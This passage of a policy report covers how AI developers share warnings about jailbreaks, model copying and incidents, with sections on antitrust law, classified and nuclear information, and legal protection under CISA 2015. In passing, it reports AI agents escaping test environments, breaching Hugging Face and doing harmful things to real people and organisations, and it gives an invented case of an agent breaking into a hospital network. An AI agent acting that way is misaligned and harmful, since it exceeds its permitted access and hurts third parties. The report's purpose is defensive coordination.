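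They recommend that companies publish reports on what they have done to meet such commitments. The FMF could do this without exposing anyone's weaknesses by publishing the number of warnings each year, the median time between finding a flaw and warning the other members, and the share of recipients that confirmed a fix. The median time would be the most useful for judging whether the channel works in an emergency.

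### Sharing information about model copying

The best-known use of the FMF's channel concerned a threat to the companies' own business. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the FMF to share information about "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on the answers of a more capable one. It is adversarial when a developer does it on a large scale and breaks the terms of service of the company whose model it is copying.

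One objection is that the three companies were protecting their revenue and presenting it as a safety measure. Chinese state media described the effort as a sign of American "anxiety over China's rapid progress", according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026). Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, made the safety argument to a congressional subcommittee in June, saying that distillation transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards. If the copier releases the new model openly, he said, attackers can use it without any company monitoring them (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

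Both accounts are probably true. A copied model with strong hacking skills and no safeguards is dangerous, and it is also a cheaper competitor. The commercial interest helps explain why the companies cooperated. In the example above, A gains when B gets into trouble. But when a Chinese developer copies B's model, A gains little and faces a stronger competitor, so A has good reason to help B stop the copying. The case shows that rivals can share information through the channel, but it gives little evidence about whether a company would use it to give a warning that helps only a competitor.

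Antitrust concerns also limited the cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports Meserole's testimony that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even in discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The companies could therefore compare signs of copying, such as suspicious accounts and network addresses, but not plan a joint response. In April, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to comment on the arrangement but said of AI companies' cooperation that "it's certainly something that we monitor", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

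### Developers outside the forum

Just Security notes that SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, does not belong to the FMF, and neither do any startups or smaller companies. The FMF said in February that it intended to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Until that happens, a warning about a jailbreak that works on every model can reach only six companies through the FMF, and the rest remain exposed.

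A developer outside the FMF can still contact a rival directly, usually through the rival's security team. The message should contain much the same information as a first notice to a hospital. The sender can include a short test that shows whether the rival's model has the flaw, so the rival can check the claim itself. The message should leave out customers, prices and product plans, which the rival doesn't need.

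If the rival doesn't respond, or the sender doesn't know whom to contact, a government can pass on the warning. Meserole testified that many frontier developers have voluntary channels with the US government, including one with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NIST centre that tests advanced models. The sender loses some control, however, because officials may act on the warning instead of forwarding it, as Anthropic discovered in June after Amazon took its concerns to officials.

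A broader channel may eventually come from the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which a group of over 120 organisations convened by Nvidia proposed in August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. The draft covers both open and proprietary systems. It provides for confidential reports of incidents and near misses, prompt notice to affected organisations, and governance that no single vendor can control. The group published it as a proposal for others to help develop, so nobody could have used it in that summer's incidents.

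Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own safety standards body, which they hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its standards could require companies to have a contact for urgent warnings, but someone would still have to send the warnings.

### What antitrust law allows

The main US antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A lawyer who has to approve a warning to a rival would consider roughly these questions:

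1. **Is there an agreement?** A company that sends a technical warning and asks for nothing in return has hardly agreed to anything. A standing exchange such as the FMF's is an agreement.
2. **Does the agreement itself limit competition?** Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of the companies' reasons. An agreement to limit output may fall into this group.
3. **If it only exchanges information, what is the likely effect?** Here courts usually apply the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against the benefits. The National Law Review explains that the agencies look at the purpose of the exchange, the nature of the information and the likely effect on competition.

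Antitrust risk usually depends most on what information developers share. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a law firm's analysis from October 2026, places technical threat information at the safer end and joint decisions about the pace of development at the riskier end. The ratings below extend its reasoning to an emergency.

| What the companies exchange | Antitrust risk | Reason |
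|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak, a test for it, a fix, or signs of an attacker | Low | It helps each company protect its own model |
| An account of an incident and its cause | Low | The same, if it leaves out business plans |
| What an unreleased model can do | Moderate | It reveals a future product |
| Release dates or spending on training | High | Rivals could adjust their own plans |
| Prices, costs or customer lists | High | Rivals could use them to fix prices or divide up customers |
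| A joint decision to delay a release or withdraw a model | Very high | It is an agreement to limit output |

The FMF's third category, capabilities of concern, is the most delicate to share. If a developer warns its rivals that its next model can design a dangerous virus, they get useful safety information, but they also learn what the model can do. The developer could reveal less by describing the danger and how to test for it, without saying which model showed the ability or when it plans to release that model.

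Sending sensitive business data through an intermediary does not by itself make sharing it safe. The Justice Department sued Agri Stats, which collected and distributed data from meat processors, claiming that the exchange helped them raise prices and reduce output. The case has since settled, according to the American Action Forum. An intermediary for AI companies is unlikely to face such a claim if it handles only jailbreaks.

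In an emergency, developers can easily slip from warning each other into making decisions jointly. If developer A tells developer B about a jailbreak and B then withdraws its model, B has made its own decision and neither company faces much legal risk. If they agree that both will withdraw their models until Monday, so that neither loses customers to the other, they have agreed to limit output. That may be safest for the public, but Just Security points out that such coordination could be illegal whatever the motive, and that courts have been unsympathetic to public safety arguments. An official who wants several models offline could ask each developer separately, which would carry less risk than having the developers settle it among themselves.

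### Getting legal reassurance in time

In April 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) addressed a similar problem in a joint statement meant to reassure companies that wanted to share information about cyber threats. According to Cooley's *FTC and DOJ*, the agencies considered this information very different from prices, output or business plans, and thought sharing it was usually good for competition. The statement gave no exemption from antitrust law. The National Law Review notes that companies must design the exchange properly, and that the agencies warned against using it as a cover for fixing prices or dividing up markets.

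The statement still appears to stand. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, treated it as current in September 2026 and said the administration was considering an update for AI, according to a Bloomberg report in Perfil, *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. But the agencies have withdrawn some of the guidance around it. In 2014 they relied on their general guidelines for collaboration between competitors, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2014) stressed. They withdrew those guidelines in late 2024 and were asking for comments on a replacement in February 2026. They had also withdrawn health-care policies with safe harbours for some exchanges of information, according to DLA Piper (2026).

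A developer can probably rely on the statement when it warns a rival about an active cyberattack. A warning about a jailbreak that helps people hack also fits the statement reasonably well. The statement less clearly covers a jailbreak that helps someone make a pathogen, though the reasoning would be much the same. It does not bind state authorities or private companies that sue, although a court may find it persuasive.

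Companies that want more certainty can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask it to state in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. The 2014 statement built on an October 2000 business review letter to an electricity research institute that wanted to help companies share information about physical and cyber threats. The department saw no likely problem as long as participants did not discuss prices, purchasing or future products. But these procedures often take months, according to Just Security, so a company needs to ask long before an emergency. A standing channel like the FMF's could rely on such a letter, although the FMF's public accounts of its agreement do not mention one.

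Two statutes also offer some protection, but only to companies that prepare. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the legal risk of certain joint projects. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this protection as partial, and Just Security argues that the Act's notification process suits formal contracts better than urgent calls between researchers. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows government-sponsored voluntary agreements between companies, but an agreement must be in place before companies can act under it, so without one, Section 708 doesn't help a developer that needs to warn rivals about a jailbreak the same day.

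A developer can therefore send a one-way technical warning without any preparation and point to the 2014 statement if anyone objects. That is enough for the most common kind of emergency. Companies that want to plan a joint response or exchange details about unreleased models need legal advice, and preferably a letter, beforehand.

### Whether companies need an exemption

Developers and officials disagree about whether this is good enough. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" as part of a proposal to slow AI development. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because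 both can keep out competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules under a waiver.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company did not need a waiver to talk to Anthropic and Google about safety. Woodward offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and said none had asked. This makes it harder to believe that antitrust law was the companies' main obstacle, at least by then. The following month, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators, but to request a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

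The case for changing the law rests on how companies behave. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter cooperation even when it is clearly beneficial. According to Just Security, employees at leading developers often say privately that their lawyers' caution is a central reason they don't collaborate more. An engineer who finds a jailbreak on a Saturday may not want to spend the weekend getting legal approval to warn rivals, even if the lawyers would eventually agree that the warning is legal.

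In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two House members introduced a bill that would protect companies that share information or help one another with specified AI security risks. These include biological and cyber weapons, loss of oversight over AI, and copying by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security. The bill would also protect joint delays if the companies notified the Justice Department first. The article in Just Security supports the bill. Its authors, who work with an institute that advised the sponsors, point out that Congress still found it necessary after the 2014 statement to pass a law protecting companies that share cyber threat information.

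Under the bill, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing one of the listed risks. This is a sensible safeguard against cartels. But companies that share information about model copying also want to protect their sales, so a court that read "exclusive" literally might deny protection to the kind of cooperation they have found easiest.

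The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts in November about agreements to slow or coordinate releases. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, and one wanted "prompt (!)" answers to requests for business review letters. Prompt guidance seems the right priority for emergencies. The agencies could state in a page or two that developers may tell one another about jailbreaks, attackers, incidents and fixes, whatever kind of harm is involved. That would not require deciding the much harder question of whether companies should be able to slow down AI together.

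### What developers told one another in the summer of 2026

The Hugging Face breach in July tested these channels, but little is public about who told whom. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not yet know whose agent was responsible. After OpenAI identified its own agents, the two companies investigated together, Buie-Moltz reports.

Hugging Face is not a member of the FMF, so it had no standing channel for asking all the leading developers whether the agent was theirs. Its public statement served much the same purpose, since any developer testing agents that week could read it and check its logs. Hugging Face might have got an answer sooner by privately asking each developer's security team on 13 July. The FMF could do this for victims with little effort by forwarding a description of an attack to its members and asking them to search their records.

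Other developers that ran similar tests also needed to know whether their own agents could escape the same way. There is no known public record of an FMF notice about the breach, or of OpenAI warning other developers before its announcement on 21 July. Either may have happened, since the FMF keeps its exchanges confidential. Lehane said that by mid-September OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, which suggests that the talks began around August. He did not say what the companies had told one another, and neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind responded to NDTV Profit's request for comment.

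In early August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The Institute could see that the problem affected both companies because it had tested models from each. Such a tester can warn every developer whose models it tests without relying on them to report flaws to each other, and it has no sales to lose by doing so.

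## Sharing when the information is secret or dangerous

An engineer who warns a rival company about a jailbreak can usually describe the whole method, but this is harder if the jailbreak produces working instructions for a weapon or if a government learned about it from an informant. Information can be hard to share because a government has classified it, because it is dangerous in itself, because export controls cover it, or because it is a trade secret. These differences matter in an emergency, though people tend to call all such information "sensitive". A company can decide within minutes to reveal its own trade secret, but it needs the government's permission to pass on classified information.

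### Four constraints

| Constraint | Who may receive it | Why disclosure is unlawful or unwise | How fast permission can come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information | People whom an agency has found eligible, who have signed a nondisclosure agreement and who need to know | Criminal, civil and administrative penalties | Often months for a clearance, but possibly hours under an emergency rule |
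| Dangerous material | Anyone who needs it to test or repair a safeguard and can store it safely | It could help someone cause mass harm, though often no law forbids sharing it | As fast as the developer's own safety staff can decide |
| Export-controlled technical data | Anyone the rules allow, which may exclude foreign colleagues in the same office | Releasing it without a required licence is an offence | At once if an exclusion applies, otherwise weeks or months |
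| Trade secrets | Anyone the owner chooses, preferably under a nondisclosure agreement | The owner may lose its advantage and its legal protection | The same day, if the company owns the secret |

The access rules in the first row come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which governs most classified information in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022) summarises the penalties.

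One incident can involve all four kinds of restricted information. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a missile manufacturer's network and copies a design. The design is the manufacturer's trade secret, and export controls may also cover it. The agent's method may be dangerous, and the missile's intended use may be classified. The developer can still tell the manufacturer when the agent got in and which server it used. Agencies must mark which portions of a classified document are classified. A developer can mark its own reports the same way, so that a restricted paragraph doesn't delay the rest.

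For most dangerous material, developers have no official to ask about who may see it. If a model gives a working answer about a pathogen, its developer has to decide who sees that answer. Few recipients need the answer itself; a rival's safety team, for example, needs to know what form of question defeats the safeguard, and it can test that with a harmless question of the same form.

Export controls can apply even if nothing leaves the country. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague, US law generally treats this as an export to that person's country, although permanent residents and refugees are exempt. The controls on technology for hacking tools exclude vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response, including exchanges with the people responsible for fixing the problem. A developer can probably rely on this exclusion to tell a hospital how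 the developer's AI agent broke into its systems, but the exclusion would not cover a warning that contains controlled data about missiles.

Protecting trade secrets is the weakest reason to withhold information about a flaw, because recipients can usually fix the flaw without knowing the secrets. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers give commercially sensitive details, such as how they train a model, only to government. Independent experts and rivals that also contribute reports would receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards. The paper concedes that the two kinds of information overlap, since a method for making a model safer may also make it a better product.

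### Classified information in both directions

In June 2026, officials reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had used the Fable 5 jailbreak, and Anthropic said nobody had told it. If the suspicion came from classified intelligence, an official could not have shared the details with an engineer who lacked a security clearance. The people able to search Anthropic's logs would then have had no lawful way to learn what to look for, unless someone prepared a version of the intelligence they were allowed to see.

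Information can also become restricted on its way from a company to the government. Under the executive order, an official can classify a company's test result, however alarming, only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, and the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause. A result that a company produces for an agency may meet the first condition. If a government contractor or licensee thinks its own information needs to be classified, it must protect the information and send it promptly to the right agency, which has 30 days to decide. Until the agency decides, the company doesn't know whether it may warn a rival, and most emergencies will be over before the 30 days are up.

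An agency may classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new. Suppose five developers each report that someone used their model to study a different port. If an agency combines the reports and discovers that one foreign service is mapping the whole country's ports, it may classify that finding, and the developers would then be unable to read a warning based on their own reports.

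A newer executive order, signed on 2 June 2026, could make this more common. It invites developers to give agencies access to their most advanced models 30 days before any other organisation gets them, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and agencies will use a classified benchmarking process to decide which models qualify. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* reports that the director of the NSA controls the designation. If the tests stay secret, officials might tell a company that its model has crossed a threshold for hacking skill without telling engineers who lack security clearances which skill. A developer that takes part should agree with officials in advance on what they will tell the people who have to fix the model.

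### Nuclear information

Information normally becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it, but nuclear weapons information is an exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created a category called Restricted Data, which the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that such information is restricted from the moment it is created, even if someone works it out from public sources. A model's answer could therefore be Restricted Data before any official has seen it. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the weights of an openly released model might be restricted too, if users can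 extract nuclear secrets from them.

The criminal penalties apply to someone who communicates the data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe the data will be used to do so. An engineer who reports a dangerous answer to the Department of Energy hardly fits that description. But Zhang and Henderson write that in *United States v. Progressive*, the 1979 case that tested the doctrine, the judge seemed to take "reason to believe" as given once the government had shown that the information could do harm. He temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, which its author had based on interviews and public material. The government dropped the case later that year after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the injunction.

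A developer usually can't tell whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct. Someone with classified knowledge could, but their confirmation would probably be classified too. The developer should therefore treat any plausible answer as correct. It should stop reproducing the answer, secure the existing copies and tell the Department of Energy what kind of question produced it, without sending the answer by ordinary email. It can still warn other developers the same day that a particular jailbreak gets past nuclear safeguards, as long as it leaves out the answer and whether experts have confirmed it.

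### Staff without clearances and foreign employees

Few engineers at AI companies need a security clearance for their ordinary work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies have been hiring people familiar with classified work. A former intelligence officer knows whom to call, but still needs current eligibility, a signed agreement and a need to know before an agency can share classified information.

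A developer may be unable to act on secret information if only one manager is cleared to receive it. Suppose officials tell the manager that a hostile service opens its accounts through a particular reseller. The manager can't ask an uncleared engineer to search for that reseller's customers without giving away the secret. The manager should get the officials to approve the exact instructions for the engineers before the briefing ends.

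*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, calls for governments to share classified threat intelligence with AI companies and for personnel vetting to be adapted to jobs with access to sensitive AI capabilities. Some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but RAND, the research institute where several others work, had independent reviewers check for bias.

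US agencies normally give clearances only to citizens, so a foreign researcher who understands a flaw better than anyone else may not be allowed to read the government's report about it. Export rules can also bar the same person from technical discussions with colleagues. A developer should know before an emergency which staff on each shift may receive each kind of information.

The FBI has charged a Saudi employee of OpenAI with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, the criminal complaint alleges that the company used the room for confidential discussions, including some about its dealings with government. The charge is unproven, and Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, did not claim that a state was behind it. The case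 is a good reason to search a room for devices before a restricted briefing, but not to exclude all foreign staff from emergency work. Excluding them would shut out many loyal engineers and would not stop a citizen from hiding the same device.

### Summaries, emergency access and matching

Intelligence agencies have long written reports with a "tear line". The classified account is above the line, and a short version that officials can give to people without clearances is below it. The White House's 2009 order directs officials to prepare such versions whenever practicable, at the lowest possible classification or unclassified. A good summary for a developer would include what to search for, which dates to cover, what to do with a match and how confident the agency is, but not how the agency knows.

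This works less well if the search term could expose the source. If an informant heard an email address in a private conversation and the developer promptly closes the account linked to it, the group may work out who the informant is. The agency could ask the developer to watch the account for a while before closing it, or include the address in a longer list of suspicious ones.

Officials can also show the secret itself to someone without a clearance. People sometimes call this a one-day clearance, but the rule only authorises a disclosure and gives the person no lasting status. The order lets an agency head or a designee do it in an emergency, if lives are in imminent danger or the country needs defending. FindLaw's *Emergency authority* sets out the conditions:

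- Officials must disclose the minimum, to as few people as possible.
- They must brief the recipients on their duties and obtain signed nondisclosure agreements.
- A government body must keep physical custody of the material in all but the most extraordinary cases.
- The official must notify the agency that produced the information within 72 hours, or as soon as the emergency permits, and no later than 30 days afterwards.

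The official doesn't need that agency's consent, even if the agency has marked the material as requiring it, so permission could take an hour if the right person answers the phone. But the theft of a company's research may not count as a threat to life or to the homeland. Recipients can't tell their colleagues what they have read, so an engineer who can make the fix alone is a better choice than the chief executive. Restricted Data falls under the Atomic Energy Act, and officials shouldn't assume that the emergency rule covers it.

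A trusted intermediary can compare two companies' secret data without showing either company the other's data. For example, two developers may want to know whether they have banned the same people. Each runs its banned users' email addresses through a mathematical function that always turns the same address into the same fingerprint and is hard to reverse. The intermediary receives only the fingerprints. If 3 of 400 match, it tells both companies which three, and neither learns anything about the other's remaining users. The companies must mix a shared secret key into the function and keep that key from the intermediary. Otherwise, the intermediary could fingerprint a long list of known addresses and see which ones appear.

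Fingerprints work only for exact matches. Changing one word of a jailbreak changes its fingerprint completely, so an intermediary that compares jailbreaks needs analysts or a model to read the text. If some of the reports are classified, the analysts also need clearances. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an AI threat fusion centre, an office where analysts combine information from several organisations. Participants in the study by Gekker and colleagues ranked trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance among the priorities they considered, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. A fusion centre would also be a tempting target, because a spy who got in could read every company's weaknesses at once.

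### The nuclear classifier

Another approach is to share a detector instead of the secret. The Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, an early example, is a booklet that helps readers spot unmarked nuclear secrets. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that looks after nuclear weapons, applied a similar idea to chatbots. Some of what the NNSA knew about which questions would help a bomb-maker had to stay classified, and Anthropic needed to protect its users' data in the conversations it held.

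In April 2024, NNSA staff began testing whether Claude would give away dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that they used a top secret environment. After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could see. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, which sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. It then generated artificial test conversations from the NNSA's example prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and they repeated the process to improve it.

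The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful test conversations, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% correctly overall. These figures are consistent only if about 73% of the test conversations were harmful, since 0.052 × 0.73 gives the overall error rate of 3.8%. In real use, nearly all conversations about nuclear topics are harmless. If there were about 300 test conversations, only around 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags almost 4% of harmless conversations could still flag none of those 80.

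Anthropic found false alarms once it ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. During events in the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. These results are encouraging, but they come from Anthropic and don't show how many real attempts the classifier misses.

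Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025 and said it would share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Five months later, the FMF's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) still described restricted information as a significant barrier for developers, who struggle to design tests or set thresholds without realistic threat details. The FMF's workshops had avoided weapons design and concentrated on theft of nuclear material and sabotage of nuclear plants. The update listed tests that need no sensitive or classified information as possible future work. It mentioned classifiers as a possible safeguard but did not report that any other member had adopted Anthropic's. It also argued that a bomb-maker's main obstacle is obtaining nuclear material, which makes the 5.2% that the classifier missed less alarming than it would be for a weapon that depends mostly on knowledge.

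Getting from the first tests to the announcement took 16 months, so nobody could build such a detector during an emergency. Once companies have one, though, an agency can send them a new warning sign within hours. Companies should share the detector under an agreement and not publish it, because an attacker with a copy could keep rewording a question until it got through.

### One warning at three levels

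In the following invented example, a government agency and a developer discover that a foreign group is using a jailbreak to prepare attacks on water utilities. They first write to cleared officials:

> The group behind 14 accounts on [developer]'s model works for a foreign intelligence service. We have high confidence in this because a source inside the group told us on 3 March. The group is using a jailbreak to prepare attacks on the control systems of three water utilities, named below. It plans to act before 12 March and does not know that we are watching.

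The safety teams at rival developers receive this version:

> A capable group is using a jailbreak to get help with attacks on industrial control systems. We have high confidence in this but cannot tell you why. The jailbreak probably works on your model too. Please run the attached test, which asks a harmless question. If your model answers, your safeguard has failed. Then search your logs from 20 February for the attached pattern. Send us the result by 18:00 and do not forward this message.

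The public version is shorter:

> Attackers are using AI tools to prepare attacks on water utilities. We know of no successful attack, but utilities are still checking. If you run a utility, disconnect control systems from the internet where you can, change remote-access passwords today and call the number below. We will publish an update at noon tomorrow.

The officials' version has the most detail but reaches the fewest people who can act on it, because the utilities' engineers and the rival developers probably can't see it. The rivals can repair their models, but they don't know who the group is or which utilities it has chosen, so they will find it harder to recognise the group if it changes its method. The public version leaves out the jailbreak, so a small developer outside any sharing agreement won't learn that its own model needs fixing. Outsiders also can't verify the warning. The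 attackers can read it too, so officials should call the three utilities privately before publishing it.

### How secrecy can hide failures

Secrecy protects informants and keeps dangerous methods away from attackers, but it can also protect the people who made a mistake. A developer may call a report too dangerous to publish when its real concern is that the report shows how badly a safeguard failed. An agency that did nothing with a warning for two weeks may want to keep the warning's date secret. If disclosure would embarrass both the developer and the agency, neither has much reason to object to secrecy.

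The White House's order forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law or administrative error, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify information, they must leave it unclassified. People with authorised access can challenge a classification without retribution and appeal to a panel of several agencies. But most rivals, victims and journalists can't use this procedure because they have never seen the information. An agency head can appeal the panel's decision to the president, and the information stays classified in the meantime.

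These limits apply only to classification. A company that withholds a report as too dangerous or commercially sensitive usually doesn't have to convince an official that the report is either, unless a law requires the company to report. Its claim may be honest, but outsiders can't check it.

One remedy is to record every decision to withhold information during an emergency. The record would name the person who decided, the intended recipient, which of the four constraints applied and what event would end the need for secrecy. For a jailbreak, that event might be the day the last affected developer deploys a fix. The order already requires officials to set a date or event for declassification. If they can't determine an earlier one, the default is ten years, and the limit is usually 25. Developers need to learn from a failed safeguard much sooner, so a first review of the decision 30 days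 after the fix would be more useful.

Someone who didn't work on the response should carry out the review. Kolt and colleagues would give independent experts the same safety-critical information that participating developers receive, provided the experts can keep it secure. Experts with clearances could examine the withheld material and, without revealing it, publish how many items they reviewed, how many they thought should have been released, and whether secrecy had delayed a repair.

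Every additional reader increases the risk of a leak, and a reviewer who depends on an agency for access may hesitate to criticise it. A small panel with fixed terms would reduce both problems. Officials might also write better summaries during the emergency if they knew a reviewer would later ask why they hadn't sent one.

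## Protecting those who share from lawsuits and penalties

A developer that reports an incident early and candidly creates a record of what it knew and when. Regulators, prosecutors and people suing the company can all use that record against it. Suppose an imaginary developer's agent has broken into a hospital's network, and the security team drafts this report for the government:

1. The agent got in through a flaw in the hospital's appointments software.
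2. It connected from the three network addresses below and copied 40 files.
3. Changing two settings in the software blocks this method.
4. Our monitoring system flagged the same agent twice last week, and nobody read the alerts.
5. In May, a manager postponed a fix that would have sent those alerts to staff on duty.

The first three sentences would help the hospital and anyone else who uses the software. The government would learn the most about how to prevent the next incident from the last two, but the developer's lawyer will want to delete them. A state could cite them to show that the company ignored its own safety framework, and patients could use them to prove negligence.

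Legal risk is only one reason companies keep quiet about incidents. Developers disclosed many of the agent breakouts of summer 2026 weeks or months late, and some only after independent researchers had found them, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report published by CNA. Embarrassment or slow investigations could also explain those delays, and legal protection would do little about either.

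### What the 2015 Act protects

US law already gives some protection to the first three sentences of the draft. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 permits companies to share technical information about cyber threats with one another and with the federal government. They need no contract, membership or prior approval, so a developer can rely on the Act the day it discovers an incident. (Lawyers call the law CISA 2015, which invites confusion with the agency CISA.)

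The Act responded to failures to share information. In May 2000, an information-sharing body for financial firms learned of the ILOVEYOU computer virus hours before the government did, but didn't alert the relevant agencies directly. CNAS's *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) describes this case and lists the risks companies then ran by reporting a weakness, including shareholder lawsuits and antitrust scrutiny.

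Private companies and state and local governments may all share under the Act, but a foreign government doesn't qualify as a partner. They must have what the Act calls a cybersecurity purpose, which the Heritage Foundation quotes as protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a threat or vulnerability. The Act covers two kinds of information:

- A **cyber threat indicator** is information necessary to describe or identify a threat. Examples include a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, and the harm an incident has caused or could cause, including a description of stolen data.
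- A **defensive measure** is a technique or tool that detects, prevents or reduces a threat.

In the draft report, the flaw, the addresses and the description of the copied files are indicators, and the change of settings is a defensive measure. The unread alerts and the postponed fix describe how the developer manages its staff. A court would probably not consider them necessary to identify the threat.

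Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information that it knows identifies a specific person and that isn't directly related to the threat. It can do this by hand or with software. The developer in the example could leave in an attacker's email address but would have to remove patients' names from the 40 files.

A company that follows these rules gets several protections, which Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) and CNAS summarise:

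- **Lawsuits:** Nobody can successfully sue the company for sharing the information.
- **Antitrust:** Companies may exchange indicators and defensive measures without breaking antitrust law.
- **Public records:** Journalists and competitors cannot obtain the information through freedom-of-information requests.
- **Regulation:** Regulators face limits on using the information against the company.
- **Secrets:** The company keeps its trade-secret rights and its legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with its lawyers.

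Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) also stresses that the Act applies "notwithstanding" other laws. A developer sharing a genuine indicator can therefore invoke the Act against privacy rules that might otherwise stop it from passing on a user's data.

These protections cover sharing information about an incident, but not the incident itself. The hospital cannot sue the developer for telling other companies about the attack, but it can still sue over the break-in. The limit on regulators covers only a company's *lawful* activities, and an agent's intrusion into someone else's network may not be lawful. The government may also use what it receives to investigate certain crimes, including computer fraud, which poses little risk to a company reporting a stranger's attack but might expose a developer reporting its own agent.

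A company that shares data with the federal government also generally has to use a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security to be protected against lawsuits. But the October 2026 guidance on control incidents invites developers to report to NIST and the NSA, which are not part of that department. A developer could send the technical details through the Homeland Security channel first and then discuss them with the other two agencies, because the Act makes an exception for follow-up conversations about an indicator already shared.

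### Repeated lapses

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and has since let it expire twice.

| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed for just over six weeks |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a short extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed again |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a second extension |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a third extension |

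Congress made the February extension retroactive to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein. That helps companies that shared information during the gaps, but they couldn't have counted on it when they decided to share. The extension left the definitions unchanged, as Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) notes.

Congress most recently extended the Act in a temporary funding law. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has held up a longer renewal because he wants it to address his concerns about free speech. The industry groups pressing for renewal say that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, also depends on the Act's protections.

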